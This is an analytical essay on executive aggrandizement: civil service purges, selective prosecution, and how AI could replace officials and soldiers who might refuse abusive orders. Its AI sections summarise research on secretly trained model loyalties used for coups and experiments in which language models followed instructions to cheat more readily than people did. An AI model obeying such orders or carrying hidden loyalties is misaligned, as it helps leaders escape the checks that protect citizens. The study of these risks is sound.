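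A lower retirement age applies to everyone above it, so it looks impartial even when the government mainly wants to remove particular people. In 2018 Poland lowered the age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have retired about a third of the court. That October the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the change while the case was pending, and the judges returned to work. Its earlier ruling on Hungary's judges came after the government had filled many of the vacancies, and reinstating someone is much harder once a successor has started work.

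### Reclassification, layoffs and essays in the United States

The Trump administration removed job protection by moving posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which covers career staff who influence policy. Trump had created a similar category, Schedule F, shortly before the 2020 election, but Joe Biden abolished it. The new rule appeared on 5 February 2026 and was estimated to affect 50,000 people, about 2 percent of the federal workforce (Luhby, *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*, 2026). Reclassified staff can't contest the reclassification or appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases (Black Enterprise, *Trump Administration Reclassifies 50,000 Federal Employees*, 2026).

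In June 2026 Trump signed an order moving the first posts, nearly 8,000, into at-will employment. Agencies had a week to reclassify the staff (Wagner 2026, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). The total is far below the estimate, but about 97 percent of the posts are at or above GS-15, near the top of the pay scale (The Spokesman-Review, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 senior federal workers*). People at this level are best placed to stop an improper order before it reaches their juniors. The order is in force, and several lawsuits against the policy were pending when Trump signed it.

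About 317,000 people left the federal government in 2025, most of them by resigning or retiring, according to the government's personnel office. About 154,000 had accepted an offer to stop work and stay on the payroll for some months. Many accepted because they expected to lose their jobs. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let agencies go ahead with plans for large layoffs while unions challenged them.

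In another case, Judge William Alsup found that the administration had unlawfully dismissed thousands of recently hired or promoted staff, but he declined to reinstate them. He explained that "too much water has passed under the bridge" (quoted in Bednar), because many had found other work and some of their posts no longer existed. Suits over other layoffs were still pending at the end of June 2026.

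The administration also changed how it hires. Since mid-2025, applicants for many federal jobs have had to answer short essay questions. One asks how they would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and invites them to pick one or two that matter to them. Unions sued in November 2025, arguing that this was a political test. The personnel office denied that and told agencies not to use the answers as one. The essays were still part of the process in June 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review. Even if nobody scores the answers for loyalty, the question probably discourages people who would have to feign enthusiasm, and since they were never hired, there is no dismissal for a court to review.

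### The Supreme Court on removal power

American civil service protections come from statutes rather than the text of the Constitution, as Huq told Gultasli. They would therefore disappear if the courts decided that the Constitution gives the president unlimited power to dismiss civil servants.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve,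 citing the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

The majority did not say whether the ruling affects career staff. It referred to the president's "subordinates", a word that could cover a border guard as well as a commissioner. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that this language was "extraordinarily broad" and that the Court had named no exception for civil service protections. Bednar thinks the only defensible reading limits the decision to top officials, because the majority did not overrule older rulings that let Congress protect those below them. But he expects the administration to use the broader reading.

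Lower courts have begun to rule on these dismissals. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a Manhattan prosecutor and the daughter of the former FBI director James Comey. It cited Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, and the laws of the United States, without naming a statute. On 26 October 2026 Judge Furman ruled that the dismissal violated civil service law and that Congress may protect prosecutors like her. The department says it will appeal, according to ABC News' *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*. In *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, Chuzi (2026), a lawyer for dismissed employees, describes this decision and another in the Comans case as important for career staff who received similar dismissal letters.

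Comey's victory also shows how little a court can do once time has passed. The ruling took fifteen months, and she had found another job after five, so she received five months of back pay and a declaration that her firing was unlawful. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* explains that her case could be heard in court because the government had relied on the Constitution instead of civil service law. Most dismissed employees must go first to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which Bednar describes as largely deferring to Trump.

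The board has already ruled that the president can remove immigration judges at will. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, agreed to reconsider the dismissal of two of them (Law360, *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*). In August, CBS News reported that the court would take up the case in the autumn (*Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*). Other immigration judges are suing separately. One judge's case survived a motion to dismiss in December, and another judge says the department fired her for taking a photograph with the folk singer Joan Baez (Foretek, 2026, *Fired Immigration Judge's Bias Suit Can Proceed*).

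*Slaughter* has already been decisive for officials at the top. In November a judge in Washington relied on it to reject a former transport safety board member's claim that Trump had removed him because he is Black (Hoff 2026, *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*).

### Should presidents control the bureaucracy?

Supporters of these changes argue that voters can't vote out career officials, so if the president they elect can't remove those officials either, nobody answers to voters for what the officials do. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that only when the president can remove subordinates "can they remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people", in a passage quoted by Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. The personnel office also says that supervisors find it very hard to dismiss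 people who perform badly or deliberately obstruct the president's directives. Officials do sometimes put their own views above the law, as Kim Davis did when she refused to issue marriage licences.

Bednar replies that job protection mainly benefits the public, because agencies cannot carry out the laws Congress has passed if their staff change every four years. He also cites research suggesting that presidents achieve their aims more through capable agencies than through tighter control of them.

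The democratic argument is fairly strong for the heads of agencies, who set policy. It is weaker for a prosecutor or tax inspector, who applies the law to particular people and should reach the same answer whoever won the election. If dismissals take too long, Congress could shorten the appeals without abolishing them. Scott Kupor, the personnel director, says there will be no loyalty test and the new category is for removing people whose politics interfere with "lawful orders". But once officials lose the right to appeal, the administration that gave an order also decides, at least initially, whether it was lawful.

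### Screening staff with AI

Turkey used software without AI to look for disloyal staff. After the coup attempt, a Turkish admiral, Cihat Yaycı, promoted a spreadsheet that scored military personnel for likely links to Gülen, using criteria such as their schools, bank accounts and relatives. The legal researchers Emre Turkut and Ali Yıldız described it in a 2021 report published by Statewatch, a civil liberties group. American agencies have also monitored activity on classified networks since the early 2010s to catch spies and leakers. Someone could set similar software to search for political criticism.

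Reports that the American government has done this with AI remain unconfirmed. In April 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to search staff messages for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency denied the report and said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. Two months earlier, NBC News had reported that a language model would assess federal employees' emails listing their work from the previous week, an exercise Musk described as a check that they had a pulse.

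AI would reduce the number of people needed to read civil servants' messages. Suppose an agency has 100,000 staff who each write 40 messages a day, or about a billion a year in total. At ten seconds a message, reading them would take about 1,400 people working full time. A language model could read them with only a handful of people in charge.

The software would also make many mistakes. Suppose one in a hundred of an agency's 100,000 employees meant to obstruct the government. If the software caught 90 percent of them but wrongly flagged 5 percent of everyone else, it would flag 900 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly. An agency that had to prove its case could not dismiss people on such evidence, but one that could dismiss at will might not care. The errors might even help it, because staff who can't tell what the software will flag are likely to stop writing anything critical. Turkey carried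 out its purge using ByLock lists that contained thousands of errors.

The people who could object to such a search inside an agency have become easier to fire. The posts Trump reclassified in June include those of chief information officers and others who work on data, cybersecurity and AI, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*. Kupor says the change leaves whistleblower protections intact, but unions doubt that staff will rely on those protections when they can be fired without a stated cause.

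### Doing without the staff

Until now, a large purge has also damaged the government that carried it out, because the government lost people whose work it needed. In February 2025, the US agency that maintains nuclear weapons dismissed several hundred employees and within days was trying to bring nearly all of them back.

Automation could make losing staff less damaging. The American tax service lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, and in May the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that better technology and the "AI boom" could improve tax collection. The uses that agencies had confirmed by then were more modest. For example, the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, gave its staff a chatbot while it was cutting their numbers. The chatbot helped them draft and summarise documents, which is much less than a tax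 inspector does. But if Bessent turns out to be right, officials will lose an informal protection, which is that the government could not easily manage without them.

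## What changes when AI does the work of officials and soldiers

Officials and soldiers can stop an order by refusing only if the leader needs them to carry it out. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end that dependence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Seizing or abusing power has always taken many people, including soldiers, officials and workers.
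2. Some of those people refuse, and a leader has to allow for the chance that they will.
3. AI could do their work.
4. Developers could make that AI loyal to one person, whereas people's loyalty has to be earned and kept.
5. A leader who replaced people with such AI would therefore remove a check on his own power.

They apply this to military coups and to backsliding that ends with a leader dissolving the legislature. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can run robots in place of soldiers. In April 2025 they considered existing systems too limited to help much with a coup.

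### How many people a leader still needs

Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army did not intervene. A leader could therefore stage a coup with a partly automated army, provided the human soldiers stayed in barracks. In Brazil, the navy offered Bolsonaro troops, but he could not count on the army to stand aside.

Executive aggrandizement requires almost no soldiers. Most of it is desk work, such as drafting statutes, auditing a hostile newspaper or writing dismissal letters. Language models already do some work of this kind, so the argument applies to backsliding sooner than to coups, and with much weaker AI.

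Some officials and soldiers do refuse orders, but how often they do varies a great deal. Nearly all officials complied during India's Emergency, so replacing them with software would have changed little. AI would matter most in jobs where refusal has worked, such as commanding troops and certifying elections. Forethought is particularly concerned about electoral commissions, because their purpose is to restrain the executive.

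Governments want to automate more than they have so far. The uses confirmed in earlier sections are mostly drafting and summarising. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites an American official who told the *Washington Post* in February 2025 that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team ultimately wanted to replace the human workforce with machines. A month later, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that AI should take over some of the work of civil servants.

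Less is known about military use, much of which is secret. According to Forethought, Anthropic's Claude models reportedly played some part in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting during fighting with Iran. But soldiers carried out the raid. People also still make arrests, search buildings and guard prisoners, all of which a government needs in order to jail its opponents.

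The law also requires a person to do some work. In the Adams case, a language model could have drafted the motion to dismiss in seconds, but Bove would still have needed a lawyer to sign it and a judge to approve it. Such requirements protect people only if the person signing reads the file, and an official who receives hundreds of well-written files a day from a model will be tempted to sign without reading them.

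### One model in many posts

Replacing many officials with copies of one model also changes the odds of a refusal. The table compares the twenty officials discussed above with a single model that fills all twenty posts and makes the same decision in each.

| How the order works | Chance that one official, or the model, refuses | Chance that twenty independent officials stop it | Chance that one model in all twenty posts stops it |
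|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty must act | 5% | 64% | 5% |
| Any one of the twenty can act | 90% | 12% | 90% |

Replacing, say, twenty people with a single AI model makes the check much weaker when an order needs all of them to cooperate, because there is only one chance of a refusal instead of twenty. But when one willing person would be enough to carry out the order, the model looks like a stronger check, since the leader can't turn to someone else if it refuses.

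But the leader can easily reword a refused request and ask again, and the model may respond differently. If each attempt had an independent 90 percent chance of refusal, the chance of stopping the order would fall back to 12 percent after twenty attempts. Bove could not keep asking Sassoon, who had resigned and explained why in writing. To match her, an AI system would need to keep a record of refused requests that the person asking could not delete.

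### Whether AI would be loyal

Forethought describes an open and a hidden way to build loyalty into military AI. In one of its scenarios, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without specifying which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. In the hidden route, someone at an AI company trains a secret loyalty into a model that later helps to build its successors. The loyalty passes from model to model until it reaches systems the army buys. By 2025, researchers had built simple models with hidden aims, but these took a lot of technical work and were easy to discover.

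Both routes assume that developers can make AI do what somebody wants. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current training methods often fail at this and offer no strong guarantee of working on more advanced systems. A leader who used an army of robots to carry out a coup would be relying on the same methods. This is a serious difficulty for the coup argument. It is less serious for backsliding, where the AI doesn't have to be devoted to the leader as long as it processes the files without objecting.

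### Experiments with dishonest instructions

The best evidence on whether AI objects less than people do comes from 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In the main task, a participant privately sees ten rolls of a die and reports each result, earning one cent for every point reported. Participants can therefore earn more by lying, and nobody can tell whether a particular report is a lie.

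*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, tested whether people and the language model GPT-4 would follow instructions to cheat. The researchers asked 390 people to write plain-language instructions for a reporting task, once for a human agent and once for a machine. They then gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for following them. Both nearly always obeyed honest instructions. When told to cheat fully, people obeyed 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 93 percent.

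In a second, more realistic task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, which was subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. When instructed to cheat fully, people complied 26 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 61 percent of the time. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied more often than people did.

Köbis and colleagues then added warnings, either in the developer's background instructions to the model or at the end of the user's message. An explicit ban on misreporting in this particular task, placed in the user's message, worked best. That is discouraging for government, because in a ministry the person writing that message would be the one giving the improper order.

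In other experiments, the researchers varied how people instructed a simpler machine. About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That fell to about 75 percent when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, and to about 15 percent when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit. A minister could do something similar by asking an AI system to find as much fraud as possible among groups that receive foreign money. He would not have to name an opponent or say anything an official could leak.

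The obedience figures are less useful for predicting what would happen in a ministry. The participants risked only a few cents. Officials threatened with dismissal might obey more often than the participants did, or less often because the harm would be greater. The four models tested are also old, released between March 2023 (GPT-4) and December 2024 (Llama 3.3), so current models may behave quite differently. They won't necessarily behave better, since GPT-4, the oldest, responded best to the warnings. A more relevant test would give current models the kinds of orders a ministry issues. Forethought considers existing tests of lawfulness inadequate and wants researchers to build better ones for government systems.

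### Building AI that refuses

If AI replaces officials and soldiers who might have refused illegal orders, one remedy is to build AI that refuses them too. O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, which would serve its user loyally but decline illegal orders and avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The system would read statutes and court decisions much as a lawyer does, rather than rely on programmers to translate statutes into code. Governments could not use a system in sensitive posts until someone had shown that it reliably followed the law.

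If a prison warden in the United States forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay. If an AI system in the warden's post did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a legal person. In a state with strong immunity he could not sue the state either, and the staff who withheld the medicine would have been deceived by the forged note. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), participants disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies that use AI, but few disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI less than its human officials.

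Law-following AI is most promising as a safeguard against plainly unlawful orders, like those that people in Georgia, Michigan and Brazil successfully refused. A system that followed the law would have certified Michigan's result, as Aaron Van Langevelde did, and it would not have been vulnerable to death threats.

AI companies have written rules that go beyond the law. Anthropic trains its models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of how they should behave, published in January. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says it should refuse to help concentrate power "in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

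The constitution tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether elections, courts and the press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. It also warns that laws may change in ways that make dangerous concentrations of power easier. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, instead listed uses that the company would not allow, including persecution, mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic life.

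Forethought's proposals depend less on a model's judgement. In its 2025 report, Forethought recommended that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy from several developers. It has since proposed that agencies log all their use of AI, and that software report suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. It also wants national security whistleblowers to be able to speak to Congress. These measures would put people outside the executive back in a position to object, but a committee controlled by the president's party may do nothing with the reports.

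### When parliament makes the order lawful

Executive aggrandizement is mostly legal, so it is the hardest case for AI that follows the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which someone gives an AI all the world's financial data and laws and asks it to maximize profit legally. The AI would probably find loopholes that no human could understand. A leader could likewise ask an AI for the best legal way to stay in office, and get the sort of borrowed and recombined rules that Scheppele describes.

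If an AI system had run the personnel office of Hungary's courts in January 2012, the government could have told it to retire every judge above the new age limit. Parliament had passed the law with the required votes, so a system that treated any valid statute as binding would have sent the retirement notices.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a more cautious design, in which the system predicts how a court would rule. The Constitutional Court and the EU's court both ruled against the law in 2012, so a system that predicted either ruling would have refused to carry out the law before the government could fill the vacancies. But in 2013, when Fidesz controlled the Constitutional Court, the same system would have predicted a favorable ruling and obeyed if it considered only that court. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a system should not count on judges being bribed or intimidated, but this would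 not help when the judges are lawfully appointed and sincerely agree with the government.

Law-following AI could even make a court more worth capturing. Polish judges kept resisting for years after their government had taken over the bodies above them. If every government AI system followed the highest court, one ruling could change all their behaviour overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a single judge having this power, and suggest panels of three judges chosen at random from around the country. That protects against an eccentric judge, but much less against a captured top court that can overrule the panel. In the United States, the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, so if AI has to accept them, the president can decide whether his or her own orders are lawful.

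A system that judged legitimacy could have refused in 2013 as well as in 2012, because the government was removing judges who restrained it. But in July 2026, Magyar's government wanted to end President Sulyok's term and retire the head of the Constitutional Court, so it too was removing people who could obstruct it. Human Rights Watch objected, while András Baka thought the circumstances were exceptional. The system would have had to decide a question on which serious defenders of the rule of law disagreed, and its decision would have depended partly on how a foreign company had trained it.

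The rule suggested earlier for human officials seems a reasonable compromise for AI systems too. A system would decline openly, give its reason, accept a court's decision and leave people free to do the work themselves. In the Hungarian example, it would return the retirement notices to an official, who would have to sign them. This would slow a legitimate government slightly, but abusive orders would again depend on people willing to carry them out.

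O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion that military AI should take no part in a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This works only if enough human soldiers remain. They doubt that governments should ban AI agents altogether, because the agents could improve public services and because rival states will use them. Those are good objections to a general ban, but much weaker objections to keeping people in a few posts, such as those that command troops, approve detentions and certify elections.

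### Who writes the rules

A government that dislikes a model's rules can look for a model without them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A government can also retrain a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Forethought argues that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, but it can switch suppliers or press one to drop its limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Even a company that keeps its rules may not know when officials break them, because government contracts often forbid the company from retaining any data.

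Legislation would bind every supplier. Forethought suggests putting the rules in the defence and intelligence bills that the US Congress has to pass each year. Limits on autonomous weapons rest on a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. A statute would be harder to remove, although a majority controlled by the executive could repeal it. Rules for government AI therefore have the same weakness as most other safeguards and need to be in place before anyone wants to break them.

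The other objection is that nobody elected the companies. According to *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces its constitution and "can rewrite it tomorrow". A Lawfare article adds that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to developers' values for much the same reason. They cite the anger in 2024 when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, which many people took as a sign of the company's politics.

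The case for relying on the law is strong where voters can still replace the people who make it, and weakens as a legislative majority controlled by the executive takes that ability away. A legislature could partly address this weakness by passing a few narrow prohibitions while it is still independent, such as one that forbids government AI from helping presidents stay in office after their term ends. A model would need very little judgement to apply that rule, just as Senegal's Constitutional Council needed very little in 2024. The prohibition would not have stopped El Salvador's assembly, which changed the rule on re-election before Bukele's term ran out.

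## Selective prosecution and what AI adds to it

Selective enforcement means applying a generally valid law mainly to chosen people, such as the government's opponents. The charge may be true, but the enforcement is abusive because prosecutors would have ignored the same conduct by a government supporter. El Salvador's assembly had to change the law to keep Bukele in office, but a government that only wants to punish an opponent often needs no new law, because the opponent may well have broken an existing one.

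Lawfare, a blend of "law" and "warfare", is a looser word for using legal proceedings to damage an opponent, whether or not a court convicts. It also covers baseless charges. Politicians of all parties use the word for cases they dislike, so it does little to show whether a case is abusive.

Some politicians do commit crimes, and never prosecuting them would not make a country freer. To tell an abusive case from a legitimate one, it helps to ask whether investigators started with a crime or a person, and whether they charge other people who have done the same thing. In a 1940 speech, Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, described starting with the person as "picking the man and then searching the law books". Investigators in Bolsonaro's case started with an attempt to stop an elected government taking office and worked towards the people involved, although his supporters called the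 trial lawfare.

Broad laws make it easy for prosecutors to choose a person first and then look for an offense. In the United States, section 1001 punishes false statements to the federal government. *U.S. federal judge describes and exposes President Trump’s utter incompetence* (Zuesse, 2026) reproduces extracts from a November 2026 opinion in which Judge Zia Faruqui quoted an earlier warning that the statute reaches virtually any statement, sworn or not, to virtually any federal official. Turkey makes it a crime to insult a public official. When many people have broken such a law, who gets prosecuted depends more on whom officials choose to investigate than on what the law says.

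### Why it is hard to prove

American courts judge claims of selective prosecution using a test from *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles claimed that prosecutors had chosen them because of their race. They asked to see the government's files and, as evidence, showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 similar cases the local public defender's office had closed in 1991.

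The Supreme Court refused, by eight votes to one. A defendant claiming selective prosecution must prove that the prosecution policy had a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. To see the files, he must first offer some evidence of both, including examples of people in a similar position whom prosecutors could have charged but did not. The 24 cases included no such examples. The Court reasoned that judges should presume prosecutors act properly, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess prosecutors' priorities. But the best evidence of whom prosecutors spared is usually in the files the defendant can't see.

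The test also covers people singled out for their political speech, though it has not helped them much. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government prosecuted a handful of the several hundred thousand men who had not registered for the draft. It picked them from those who had announced their refusal or been reported by others, so most were vocal opponents of registration. The Court upheld the policy because the government had not chosen them for protesting.

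A famous defendant has a further difficulty because hardly anyone is in a similar position, but he may have unusually good evidence of the government's purpose. In September 2025, for example, Trump publicly urged his attorney general to act against the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James.

### The cases against Ekrem İmamoğlu

Turkish police arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025, when he was Erdoğan's strongest likely challenger for the presidency. He has been in pretrial detention since, in a corruption case against the city government. According to The Straits Times' *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed Istanbul mayor*, the trial began in March 2026 with more than 400 defendants, and the charges carry hundreds of years in prison. İmamoğlu denies the charges.

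The smaller cases look worse for the government. In September 2026 a court sentenced İmamoğlu to just over two years for insulting a district mayor, whose conduct he had called "discourteous" at the opening of a wastewater plant. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Jailed İstanbul mayor İmamoğlu sentenced to 2 years in insult case* reports that courts had acquitted him twice, but an appeals court ordered a retrial on procedural grounds. The same advocacy group reports his own count of 12 criminal cases in two years, during which the authorities replaced 19 judges. In 2025 a court convicted him of insulting and threatening an Istanbul prosecutor who is now justice minister.

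On 18 November 2026 another court sentenced İmamoğlu and eight others to two years and one month, and banned him from politics, for allegedly offering delegates inducements at his party's 2023 congress. It acquitted İzmir's mayor, who had joined Erdoğan's party the month before, Bloomberg reported. This is the sort of comparison that *Armstrong* requires, though it doesn't show that the evidence against the two men was equal.

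Neither sentence takes effect until higher courts confirm it. The annulment of his university degree is a more immediate obstacle to his candidacy, and it required no criminal conviction. Turkey's constitution requires presidential candidates to have a degree, and Istanbul University annulled his in March 2025, citing irregularities in a transfer between universities. The top administrative court upheld the annulment and closed the case on 19 November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress*.

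Erdoğan's government denies any influence over the courts, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erdoğan-Rivale İmamoğlu zu zwei Jahren Haft verurteilt*. City contracts are a plausible place to find corruption. But *Imamoğlu handed prison sentence for insult, threat charges* (2025), from the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, reports that more than 500 people were detained in about nine months in investigations of opposition-run municipalities. To show that this was ordinary policing, the government would need to point to similar investigations of cities run by its own party.

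### The cases against James Comey and Letitia James

In September 2025, career prosecutors in Virginia opposed charging Comey with lying to Congress. The administration then put Lindsey Halligan, Trump's former defence lawyer, in charge of their office. She had never been a prosecutor, but she obtained an indictment of Comey and then one of James for mortgage fraud. She alone signed them. Comey and James denied wrongdoing. On 24 November 2025, Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both cases, ruling that Halligan's appointment was unlawful.

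The Justice Department calls the appointment a "paperwork mistake", since corrected, and argues that her title did not influence the grand juries (Law&Crime's *DOJ refuses to take 'strong medicine'*). At the appeal hearing in September 2026, two of the three judges seemed to agree that the appointment doomed the cases, according to Foretek's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* (2026). The appeal was still undecided after the November election.

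Without waiting for that appeal, the department asked two grand juries in Virginia in December 2025 to indict James again, and both declined. A federal grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. They hear only the prosecutors' side, and at least 12 must agree to indict. Refusals used to be extremely rare. In 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries declined to indict in 11. Faruqui wrote that Washington's grand jury had refused more cases in the past year than in the previous ten combined. Some of those cases arose from Trump's deployment of federal forces in the city and did not involve his critics.

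Comey faces two other cases. One accuses him of threatening Trump by posting a picture of seashells spelling "86 47", and its trial has moved to 2027 (IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Chief Vows 'We Will Not Back Down'*). The other, filed on 5 October 2026, concerns an alleged leak exactly ten years earlier. Goldsmith (2026), in *DOJ's Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser*, argues that this case came too late, because the statute requires an indictment within ten years and the department instead filed a document that no grand jury had reviewed. He adds that two sets of prosecutors in Trump's first term had declined to bring charges.

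On 30 October the judge put off deciding whether to dismiss this case while the department sought an indictment, according to *Judge puts off decision in Comey case* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026). *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid* (Deese, 2026) reports that the judge also questioned Comey's lawyers sharply, and that the department raised possible later conduct that might allow the case to continue.

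The department also avoided a grand jury in another case. On 23 October 2026, eleven days before the midterm elections, it announced charges against two former FBI officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, over statements they had made to Congress in 2023. IBTimes UK's *'Cannot Be Ignored'* (2026) reports that the FBI's director had assigned the inquiry the day after Trump called for investigations in a speech. Faruqui dismissed the case on 2 November, saying he could not "pretend that I cannot read a calendar" (CityNews' *Judge cites 'weaponization' in tossing charges for ex-FBI agents accused of lying*, 2026). The department replied that senior officials should answer for false statements to Congress and that it follows the evidence (IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Suffers Court Setback*). It can still ask a grand jury to indict.

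None of these dismissals rested on *Armstrong*. Currie relied on the rules for appointing prosecutors, Faruqui relied on the lack of probable cause, and the jurors did not have to give a reason. In August 2026 an appeals court also found that a prosecutor in New York had been serving unlawfully when he subpoenaed James, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*. The administration made these cases easier to stop by appointing its prosecutor improperly and filing late, mistakes a careful government would have avoided.

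Even when a case fails, its target loses money, time and sleep. The conservative lawyer Andrew McCarthy, quoted in Burris's *'Obviously a sham'*, thinks this is the purpose of the investigations.

### "They did it first"

Trump says that Democrats prosecuted him for political reasons. He was indicted in four criminal cases in 2023, and a New York jury convicted him in one. James had campaigned in 2018 on investigating him, which is close to what Jackson warned against. She later won a civil fraud case against him. In August 2025 an appeals court left the finding of fraud in place but threw out the penalty of about half a billion dollars as excessive.

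Erdoğan can point to a similar experience. While he was mayor of Istanbul, a court convicted him for reciting a poem. He lost his office, spent four months in prison in 1999 and was barred from standing for parliament until his party changed the rules.

These complaints have some force, but they concern the earlier prosecutors' conduct, not whether Comey lied or İmamoğlu took bribes. They can also justify almost any prosecution, since each side can treat the other's last case as the first offence. A better test is whether a government applies the same standard to its allies and its opponents. Comey's lawyers point out that the administration welcomed the dismissal of Trump's classified documents case, which was also based on a prosecutor's unlawful appointment (Law&Crime's *Comey catches DOJ saying one thing to bury Jack Smith's report*).

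### Punishment by report in Hungary

In February 2024, Orbán's government opened its Sovereignty Protection Office, which did not need prosecutors. The office's stated aim was to protect Hungary from foreign political interference. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec „putinizacji” Węgier*, a government spokesman cited "millions of dollars" from American and Brussels sources that he said went to campaign groups and newsrooms with ideological agendas.

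The office could investigate and publish reports but could not impose penalties (Antena 3's *Peter Magyar a desființat Oficiul pentru Apărarea Suveranităţii, organizație creată de Orban*). It regularly accused opposition activists, independent journalists and civic groups of serving foreign interests, and media close to the government spread the accusations (TVN24's *Zlikwidowali urząd stworzony przez Orbana. Jest decyzja parlamentu*). It also targeted academics with foreign funding, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026). Fidesz planned a bill to add fines of 25 times the foreign money received but did not pass it.

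Magyar's majority abolished the office on 30 June 2026 by 135 votes to 44. The new law describes the office as having performed no real public function (Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026)). Magyar's parliament has planned five committees to investigate corruption and abuses under Orbán, and Jackson's warning applies to them too.

### What faster reading changes

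The main limit on this kind of targeting has been the time it takes to read people's files. Suppose an agency has 100 investigators who each work 1,800 hours a year, and that 5 percent of files show an offence that prosecutors could charge. Suppose it also has 50 prosecutors, and that each case takes one prosecutor 200 hours.

| | Reading by hand | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator's time per file | 20 hours | 0.2 hours |
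| Files read in a year | 9,000 | 900,000 |
| Chargeable leads | 450 | 45,000 |
| Cases that prosecutors can bring | 450 | 450 |
| Leads per case | 1 | 100 |

AI multiplies the leads by a hundred but leaves the number of prosecutions unchanged, because the limit is now how many cases prosecutors, juries and judges can handle. With 100 leads for every case, the government has a much wider choice of whom to prosecute. It could fill its whole caseload with opponents and still have genuine evidence against each of them.

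Prominent opponents are in danger even without AI. If a government has 2,000 of them, its investigators can read all their files by hand in 40,000 hours, which is less than a quarter of the investigators' combined working time for a year. AI would cut that to 400 hours, so one willing investigator could do it in under three months without the others knowing. AI adds more to the danger for ordinary people. Reading the files of 100,000 opposition donors by hand would take the whole agency eleven years, while eleven investigators using AI could do it in one year.

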